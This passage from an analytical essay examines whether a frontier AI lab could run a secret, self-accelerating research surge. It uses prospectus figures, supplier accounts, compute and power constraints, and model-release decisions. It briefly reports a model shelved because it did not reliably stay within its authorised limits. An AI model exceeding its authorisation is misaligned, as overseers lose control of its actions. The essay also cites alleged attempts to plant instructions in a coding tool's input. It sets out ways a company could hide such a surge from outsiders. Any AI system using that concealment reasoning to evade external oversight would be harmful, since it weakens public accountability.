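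Private companies have to disclose much less than public ones. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it doesn't have to publish its accounts. It still can't legally deceive the people who buy its shares, and large investors usually negotiate rights to regular accounts and budgets in return for keeping them confidential. A company that is raising money also has a reason to tell potential investors about its best results. A few dozen investors and their advisers might therefore know about a surge at a private company while nobody else outside it did.

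### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

Anthropic's listing shows how long a company can prepare in private and how much it then has to publish. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that SEC procedures require a company to publish the prospectus and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, 147 days after the announcement. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the draft shortly before.

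Anthropic has since sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than any previous share listing.

Anyone can now read in Anthropic's filing which companies supply its chips, how much it has committed to pay them and when the contracts end. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's specialised chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. A rival can use this to estimate how much computing power Anthropic will have years from now. Anthropic did not have to reveal how it trains its models, so the filing is much more useful for noticing a surge than for copying one.

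In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Any competitor can therefore read that Anthropic intends to bring about something like a surge. Readers often discount such passages, though, because lawyers advise companies to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages.

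The changes to Anthropic's warning about acceleration may be more informative. A company selling shares has a strong legal reason to correct such a warning, because investors can sue over a prospectus that is misleading when they buy. American appeal courts have also let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. That may be why Anthropic stated on 2 November that it had already been late to identify an acceleration.

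METR published its findings at about the same time, so Anthropic was under pressure from more than the listing to be open about its pace. But the legal pressure will be weaker now that the sale is over. Anthropic's accounts to the end of September are already public, and as a newly listed company it doesn't have to file its annual report until 31 March 2027, 132 days after trading began. In that time, a company moving at five times the ordinary pace would make almost two years of ordinary progress. Anthropic could publish something sooner, and will probably announce its results before the deadline, but it could report its revenue without mentioning the pace of its research.

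A company that sold more shares to the public during a surge would again face the stronger disclosure duties, and would have to reveal the surge or risk lawsuits from the buyers. It could instead borrow privately or raise the money from partners who agreed to keep the secret, but this too would spread the knowledge to a small group.

### What suppliers' accounts give away

OpenAI publishes no accounts, but Microsoft's accounts include payments from OpenAI. According to Infobae, citing TechCrunch, Microsoft reported on 28 October 2026 that it had received $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to the end of September. The previous financial year's total was $24.1 billion, or about $6 billion a quarter. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September. Outsiders can see that OpenAI's quarterly payments have grown by about two-thirds, but Microsoft doesn't separate cloud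 services from its share of OpenAI's revenue, so the increase could come from more customers or more research.

Outsiders can also estimate OpenAI's profit or loss from Microsoft's results. In the same quarter of 2025, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion. Dividing that by its stake of about 27% implies that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in three months, although tax and changes in the stake make this a rough figure. A year later, Microsoft reported a gain of $207 million on the investment, but this may partly reflect changes in its stake, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was making money.

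Such figures are also late. When Microsoft reported on 28 October, the newest payments in its figures were four weeks old and the oldest almost four months old. The figures would reveal a surge only if it changed how much OpenAI spent, and a surge on a fixed stock of chips might not change that.

Chip makers' filings give earlier notice because they cover what customers plan to buy, but they often don't name the customers. In September 2025 Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, told investors that a new customer had ordered $10 billion worth of AI systems. Many people guessed that the customer was OpenAI. Three months later Broadcom revealed that it was Anthropic, which had ordered another $11 billion worth.

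Nvidia's filings are even harder to interpret. Nvidia reported that two unnamed customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. But its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these figures do not show which AI developers end up with the chips.

Suppliers know far more than they publish. An unexpected request for a large number of chips would reach the sales staff of a cloud company or chip maker months before it appeared in any accounts. The Tech Portal reports that several suppliers are now also shareholders, with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, joining Alphabet and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If Anthropic suddenly asked for every chip its suppliers could deliver, they could suspect a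 surge without access to its models.

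## Company accounts and whether a surge could run without new money, chips or power

Suppliers would realize that something had changed if a company ordered every available chip, but the company would need to do that only if its surge outgrew what it already had. One argument against confinement is that a surge would quickly cost so much that the company would have to turn to investors, chip makers and power companies, who would then find out. Companies' accounts can be used to test this argument, and Anthropic's prospectus has the fullest figures so far.

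### Anthropic's cash and compute bill

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and had used up very little of it. According to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes, it then held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Revaluing loans and similar instruments that investors can swap for shares accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year. Cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

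Anthropic has become richer since then. It held $131.8 billion on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. The November listing raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to founders who sold some of their own shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With the $26 billion private sale, the total is about $237 billion. Anthropic can also draw on a $15 billion bank credit line and issue up to $77 billion in convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

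Compute is Anthropic's largest cost. The company spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, which implies about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, $237 billion would pay for six years of compute, but spending will rise because Anthropic has agreed to buy much more.

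### Why the totals for its commitments differ

Published totals for these agreements range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because journalists counted different things at different dates. Bloomberg's $417 billion, relayed by Hindustan Times, covers agreements since the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion, quoted by thezvi, and Reuters' $518 billion, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, both come from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals in the public version, where Anthropic had left its own total blank. A week later, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

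| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements since the end of 2025, lasting from one to 20 years |
| $450 billion | Cloud contracts in a draft, apparently without about $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a draft, including the Broadcom leases |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals with stated amounts in October, whether minimums, upper limits or estimates |
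| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

The $518 billion is the sum of the amounts for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), SpaceX ($84.5 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). By October Anthropic had enlarged the SpaceX and Microsoft deals, and Tom's Hardware also counted smaller cloud companies and the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips from 2028.

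UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but this can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then. The six cloud deals that Tom's Hardware lists come to about $476 billion by themselves, so Bloomberg's $417 billion must leave some of them out, perhaps by counting only guaranteed minimums.

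The $895.4 billion figure leaves out planned spending on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD, because neither deal has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that a later version of the prospectus gives $900.9 billion. With the two unpriced deals, Anthropic's planned spending exceeds $1 trillion.

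Whether a surge could stay confined to Anthropic depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, less than a third of what it has in hand. About $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, nearly twice what it has. Anthropic can therefore pay for a surge lasting months without raising money, but it can't meet its commitments for several years unless customers keep paying. Amodei said early in 2026 that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt the company.

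### How a company divides its compute

A surge needs chips for research, and a company that sells its models also needs chips to answer customers' requests. Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and doesn't publish how it divides them. But it has to report the cost of serving paying customers separately from the cost of research, and Tom's Hardware used those figures to estimate the split.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
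|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

This is probably the best published split for a leading AI company, but it doesn't separate training from research, or either of them from the agents that write Anthropic's code. According to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 took about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If Anthropic is similar, more than half of its compute may go to experiments and other research, and much less to training the models it sells. But the OpenAI estimate is two years old and predates the large-scale use of agents.

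Anthropic's compute split seems to weaken the argument from cost. A company with a similar split would start a surge with about two-thirds of its compute already in parts of the business that outsiders can't see. It could move chips between experiments and AI researchers without taking any from customers.

### What Anthropic would gain by serving fewer customers

Suppose that a company with Anthropic's accounts wanted more, and moved half of the chips that serve customers to research for six months. With f as the share of customer-serving chips that it moves, its research compute grows by

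f × (compute for customers / compute for research) = 0.5 × 3.02 / 5.93 ≈ 25%.

The 3.02 figure includes free users. Tom's Hardware's figures set an upper limit for customers and a lower limit for research, so the company could gain at most 25%. Even if it stopped serving customers altogether, it would gain only about 51%. With 25% more chips, six months of research would take a little under five if research sped up in proportion.

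The lost sales would be much larger than the gain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $34 billion over six months at that rate. If it served every customer half as much, it would lose about $17 billion. If it cut off free users first, it would need to take away only about 37% of the chips that serve paying customers, and would lose around $12 billion. Raising prices might reduce the loss further, because Anthropic says demand exceeds supply. But some customers would leave for a rival and not come back.

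The company could still afford it. The calculation below starts from either the $237 billion Anthropic has after its listing or the $131.8 billion it had in September. Running costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter level of about $2.6 billion a month. In all rows except the top one, compute costs rise from $3.3 billion a month to $5.9 billion, the monthly average of the payments due over the next year.

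| Case | Shortfall per month | Shortfall over six months | Months of cash left afterwards | The same, without the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of sales lost, compute costs unchanged | $3.0 billion | $18 billion | 73 | 38 |
| Half of sales lost, compute costs rise | $5.6 billion | $34 billion | 36 | 17 |
| All sales lost, compute costs rise | $8.5 billion | $51 billion | 22 | 10 |
| All sales lost, SpaceX's bill comes on top | $11.6 billion | $69 billion | 15 | 5 |

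The bottom row covers the possibility that the $70.7 billion leaves out most of the SpaceX contract, since Anthropic can cancel it during 2027. The figures are rough because they exclude sales growth, which would make the cash last longer, and spending on Anthropic's own data centres, which would use it up faster. They also count some non-cash charges as cash spending, including $2 billion in the third quarter for matching donations. None of these changes the main result that Anthropic could stop selling anything for six months and still have more than a year of cash left.

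However, diverting capacity from customers would be an expensive way to get chips. Half of the customer-serving capacity costs about $3.3 billion to run for six months at third-quarter rates, but diverting it would cost the company $12 billion to $17 billion in sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic instead bought $5 billion of extra compute on short-term contracts, explaining that customers wanted more than it could supply. This compute cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, but far less than lost sales would. A surging company could make the same purchase and give the same explanation.

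Cutting customers off would also end the secrecy it was meant to protect. More than 11,900 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and many would notice within days that they were getting half as much. Lenders would notice too. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, and Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. If Anthropic stopped selling, it might therefore break the conditions on its cheapest loans just as it began to need them.

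### Chips already on order

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if a surge began now, the company would keep receiving new chips for a year or more without placing a new order. Microsoft's minimum payments began in November, SpaceX expects to deliver the last of its capacity in December, and more of Google's chips will arrive through Broadcom in 2027. Suppliers already know about these deliveries and would have no reason to ask what they were for.

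The payments due over the next year are about 1.8 times the third quarter's annual rate, or 2.7 times if the full SpaceX bill is added. Chips also get cheaper for a given amount of computing, so these contracts might nearly keep up for a year with the usual 3.3-fold growth in leading companies' compute. In the pessimistic case in the dispute over experiments, a surge would need chips to grow as fast as its AI workforce, and the company would run short of chips within months, however much money it had.

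More money would not necessarily buy more computing capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants, so Anthropic has turned to smaller cloud companies and to leases. A sudden further order would go to companies that already treat it as a rival, or to chip makers whose output other customers have reserved.

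Contracted chips can also fail to arrive. Anthropic warned investors in November that its partners might be unable to raise the money to buy them. NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a conflict with China could interrupt supply. SpaceX can withdraw on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods in its contract end in January and March 2027. Nearly all the other large contracts require Anthropic to pay unless its supplier fails to deliver. They are a burden if sales disappoint, but they would help secure its chip supply during a surge.

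### Power for sites already running and for new ones

Software progress on a fixed stock of chips needs hardly any extra electricity, and electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. At $60 a megawatt-hour, running a one-gigawatt site for a year costs about $530 million, while Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion in a single quarter. At sites already running, a surging company would only need to keep paying for electricity, either directly or through its landlord.

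The company could also replace older chips with newer ones that do more calculations with the same electricity. This would require a delivery of chips but no new grid connection. It would temporarily interrupt work at the site, and a company that rents its chips would have to ask their owner to replace them.

New sites take years to build and involve people the company doesn't choose. Anthropic secured around 10 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity over the summer of 2026, including a 20-year lease on a data campus in Kentucky, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and much of this capacity is probably not running yet. Anthropic's prospectus lists permits, legal challenges and equipment shortages among the things that could delay power connections. In its newest projects, called Anthropic Direct, partners supply the land,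 electricity and day-to-day operation, so they would also have to deal with officials and utilities.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request to connect to the grid. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks. The promise may ease objections to new sites, but it also means utilities and regulators would be involved in any expansion.

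A company in a hurry can generate its own power. In 2024 xAI got 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines. The next year, campaigners counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the site, while xAI had applied for permits for 15. The site, Colossus 1, is now one of those that supply Anthropic with computing power. This suggests that a company willing to build this way could add a large site within a surge of several months, but that neighbours would see it.

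Outsiders who saw a new data centre would learn that its owner wanted more compute but little about why, because every leading company is building them as fast as it can. If a surge began during an ordinary construction boom, the company could hide its expansion among everyone else's. New plants would be most likely to expose a surge if the company asked for something unusual, such as emergency permits or priority over other users of the grid. Only a government could grant that, and officials would want to know the reason.

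### Start-ups and established firms

Going by its reported figures, OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. Microsoft's accounts imply that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion by the end of 2029. OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since, but Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first operating profit.

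A company that normally loses money has to raise more at regular intervals. How soon OpenAI would need to do so during a surge depends on when it last raised money, since a new round can cover a year or two of losses. If the surge began just after a round, it might end before the company needed investors again, but if it began shortly before one, the company would have to decide what to tell them. OpenAI also couldn't safely cut its sales to free up chips, because it has no operating profit to absorb the lost revenue. Outsiders can't apply the six-month example to OpenAI, since it has not published how its compute is divided for 2026.

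Google and Meta could pay for a surge out of profits from advertising and other businesses, and it would be a small item in either company's accounts. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated about $165 billion in cash and Meta's about $116 billion. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 equals about three weeks of that cash for Alphabet, or four or five weeks for Meta.

Yet Alphabet and Meta have also been raising money. The Miami Herald reports that Alphabet sought $30 billion through share offerings in 2026 and planned to sell up to $40 billion more, and Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion in October. They are building data centres faster than they can comfortably pay for from income. A surge at either company would not necessarily need outside money, because each could delay some construction or cut other spending. But because they are raising money, investors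 are already examining their AI budgets, and a sharp rise in spending could still prompt questions.

A large firm with many customers may also have more chips to move to research. If a company used 80% of its compute for customers and 20% for research, moving half of the customers' share would triple its research compute, compared with a 25% gain for Anthropic. Google and Meta don't publish such a split. Many of their chips run search, advertising and video recommendations, which bring in the profits, so moving half of those chips would be extremely costly. They could start with new chips intended for other products.

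Anthropic would probably need outside help about 12 to 18 months after a surge began, when its booked capacity stops growing, or within months if experiments held up progress. Its cash would last longer than that if customers kept paying. OpenAI might need investors sooner, depending on when it last raised money. Google could hold out longest because it designs its own AI chips and owns many of its data centres, but it still needs TSMC to make the chips and utilities to connect new sites. Google has also committed a lot of its capacity to Anthropic, a direct rival, which would be among the first to know if Google took those chips back for its own surge.

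## Interviews and release decisions on selling a model or keeping it in-house

A company that could pay for a surge without revenue from customers would still have to decide whether to keep selling to them. Selling its best model brings in money, keeps customers from moving to a rival and helps it recruit researchers. But answering customers' requests uses chips that could run experiments, rivals can use the model in their own research, and anyone with access can train an imitation on its answers. In 2025 researchers predicted what companies would choose, and those predictions can be partly checked against the companies' decisions in 2026.

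### What researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers what companies would do with AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. Twenty gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture or government action. Interviewees generally used "internal" to mean that the public and paying customers would not get the model, though government agencies might.

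| Argument | Favours | Transcripts that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model would help competitors | Keeping it | 12 |
| Chips are scarce and worth more in research | Keeping it | 10 |
| Outsiders could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would intervene against secrecy | Release | 7 |
| Some companies live on sales or value openness | Release | 6 |
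| Customers know uses that the company does not | Release | 4 |
| The secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

An interviewee could give arguments on both sides, so the counts show how often an argument came up, not how many people it convinced.

Anthropic's accounts offer a test of the argument about chips. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, a return of ten to one. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the compute used to serve paying customers in those months cost $2.38 billion, so each dollar of it brought in nearly seven. The suggested return on research is only slightly higher, and sales bring in cash immediately, while research is valuable only if it succeeds.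 In a surge, the balance would shift much further towards research, because the company would gain a growing lead as well as saving on salaries.

A start-up founder interviewed thought secrecy was less likely than people think, because companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Anthropic raised four times that amount in its November share listing, and could now operate for a long time without new investors. But investors paid so much for the shares because Anthropic had been selling its models. A company that had kept its models in-house since 2024 would not have had the money to consider a surge.

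The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted. Ten of them came through recommendations and personal contacts, some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people who already took surges seriously are probably over-represented. Even with a random sample of 20 that split evenly, the share of all researchers expecting secrecy could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The paper's abstract also gives a different figure, with 17 of 25 people expecting such systems to be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. That looser category may include some of the people who thought it would depend, but Field and colleagues don't explain how the two figures relate.

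Field worked alone to sort the arguments into categories, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. To classify each participant's overall position, the researchers gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and had it choose between "internal", "public", "uncertain/conditional" and no clear position. They published an example prompt but no measure of Claude's accuracy. Because uncertain and conditional answers shared a category, the six people in it may include some who simply didn't know.

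The most important caveat is the definition given to participants, which covered systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Companies sold models that fit this description throughout 2026, since their own researchers were using them. The ten participants who expected secrecy were either wrong or, more probably, thinking of systems closer to replacing researchers altogether. The interviews are therefore best treated as predictions about models near the start of a surge, and few such models have existed to check the predictions against.

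### How outsiders copy a model they can use

The fear of copying, which came up in six transcripts, mostly concerns distillation. In principle it takes four steps:

1. A developer chooses questions that cover the skills it wants its own model, the student, to learn, such as fixing faulty programs.
2. It sends the questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
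3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the programs to see whether they work.
4. It trains the student to write the answers that remain.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and give every possible next token a probability. If q(w) is the probability that the student gives to a token w that the teacher wrote, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

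−Σ log q(w),

added up over all the tokens in the stored answers. The sum shrinks as the student finds the teacher's choices less surprising.

A company can distil its own model more effectively than an outsider can, because it sees the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. It can train the student to reduce −Σ p(v) log q(v) at every position, where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible token v. If the teacher gives "rise" 60% and "increase" 30% in some sentence, the company can train its student on both probabilities, while an outsider who sees only "rise" learns nothing about "increase". The company therefore needs fewer examples, and it does not have to hide what it is doing.

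An outsider who trains a model on another model's answers still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. The outsider learns how the original model answers the questions it was asked, but not how the developer trained that model, so the outsider could not continue the developer's research from there.

American agencies have accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about it, which Axios describes in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA published an advisory that named six companies, and The Next Web summarises the allegations in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

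| Company | American models it allegedly used | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Organised campaigns since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, among others | Collecting written-out reasoning and training data, and attempts to plant instructions in the tool's input |
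| StepFun | Not specified | Collecting reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 |

According to the advisory, the companies used fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but not that it ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

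CyberScoop quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Figures Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 help put that claim in proportion. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

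If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the distilled data would be about 0.2% of the text used to train one large model. It may still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it got by distillation. On these figures that data would have been cheap, but DeepSeek did not have to pay for the expensive American research that made the answers good.

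The number of exchanges does not measure how much the student model improved. Just Security treats the amount of capability transferred as uncertain. Kratsios wrote in April that copies do not reproduce the full performance of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The measured lags are consistent with that. Z.ai allegedly distilled GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, and in October Z.ai's best model still scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Z.ai's own research may account for most of that score, so the comparison only suggests that distillation did not enable the company to surpass GPT-5.5.

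American companies have responded to copying by policing access to their models. The advisory recommends better detection and sharing information between companies. It also suggests that providers secretly give slightly altered answers to customers they suspect, but The Next Web objects that some of those customers will be innocent. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and released a new best model in November. So far the threat of distillation has not made any leading company stop selling its models. But a company in a surge would lose far more from a good copy, since the copy could help a rival start its own surge.

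### What new models earn

Customers move to new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports from the prospectus that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter". If that means July to September, those models brought in more than $13 billion. The release dates are consistent with this share. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, while Opus 4.6 passed six months in early August.

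The 80% figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the sales Anthropic would lose within six months if it stopped releasing models. Many customers switch models because the same company has released a better one, and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. Without new releases, their choice would depend on what rivals offered. Anthropic has enough cash to survive even an 80% loss of sales for longer than many of the surges in the growth models would take.

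Losing ground to rivals can hurt a company even if it isn't deliberately withholding a model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% from the first quarter to the second, but by only about 45% from the second to the third. At that time Anthropic had Model 2 in-house, which appeared to be stronger than anything it sold. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames much of the slowdown on released models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and similar products may be approaching saturation. Anthropic's shortage of chips would also have limited sales. Outsiders can't separate these causes, but if thezvi is right, a company that kept its best model in-house would see its revenue growth slow within a quarter.

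Old models also lose their value quickly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's customers spent. People evidently pay a lot for the best model and very little for one that a free model can match, so a company that wants to keep its income can't let its products fall behind.

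A company that keeps its best model in-house could lose revenue suddenly if it depends on a few large buyers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers accounted for roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Customers of that size can afford to test every new model and negotiate with several suppliers at once.

Anthropic has meanwhile been keeping more and more of its models' work for internal use. In its amended prospectus, it valued its own use of Claude at the prices customers pay. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that this value passed the company's monthly staff costs, excluding shares, in April 2026 and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Quarterly revenue grew less than fourfold between the first and third quarters. Some of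 the internal growth may come from staff switching to more expensive models, which raises the value even if they use Claude no more than before.

The cost to Anthropic of using Claude internally depends on what it could otherwise do with the chips. If the chips would sit idle, a dollar's worth of Claude at list prices costs about 15 cents in compute. If customers are waiting for the chips, as Anthropic says they are, it gives up close to the full dollar in sales. Anthropic told investors that internal use "compounds these gains, continuously accelerating our pace of development". It is therefore already accepting some lost sales in exchange for faster research, as the interviewees who mentioned scarce chips predicted. It also continues to sell strong models, as the interviewees who stressed revenue predicted.

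### OpenAI's decisions on three models

OpenAI made three decisions in the autumn of 2026 that fall between releasing a model and keeping quiet about it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its September claim to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts are almost useless to rivals for distillation compared with millions of exchanges, and rivals could not choose the questions. A company can win prestige and attract researchers this way without selling the model, which removes one reason to release it.

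OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra but withheld its full hacking abilities from most users. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety rules, and it began the release two days later. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The restriction did not keep Astra's hacking ability secret, because OpenAI announced the reason for it. Anthropic had earlier restricted Mythos in a similar way.

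OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. About a month later, users found GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage statistics, so OpenAI seems to have moved quickly to a successor.

OpenAI said it restricted Astra for safety reasons, and safety was also the reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The interviewees' most common argument for secrecy, however, was that a released model would help competitors. Companies have little reason to admit to that motive, since doing so would annoy customers and attract regulators, so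 their statements are weak evidence of how often it influences their decisions.

How long a company holds a model back may be more informative. A company that withholds a model only until it is safe should release it, or a successor, once it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's four months with Mythos fit this pattern, and OpenAI's quick move to GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fit too. Model 2 fits it less well, because Anthropic had no plans to release it in August even though staff were already using it heavily. A surging company could cite safety as the reason for withholding one model after another while still using them for research. Outsiders would find this reason credible because it has often been true.

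### Selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one

One of the PhD students Field and colleagues interviewed described a middle course between selling a model and keeping it in-house. A company would train a large model but not release it, because it was expensive to run and others could distil it. The company would instead distil it into cheaper models for customers. It would keep most of its revenue and use fewer chips per request, and rivals could copy only the weaker models' capabilities.

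Customers compare a model with the others they can buy, not with the ones its maker keeps in-house, so a company only has to sell something slightly better than its rivals' products. This weakens the argument that financial pressure forces companies to release their best models.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its rivals when its surge begins, then moves at five times the ordinary pace while they continue as before. It always sells a model one month ahead of the best rival's. The table shows each model's level in months of ordinary progress, relative to the leader's level at the start of the surge.

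| Month of the surge | Best rival model | Model the leader sells | Model the leader keeps | Gap between the leader's two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 27 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 60 | 51 |

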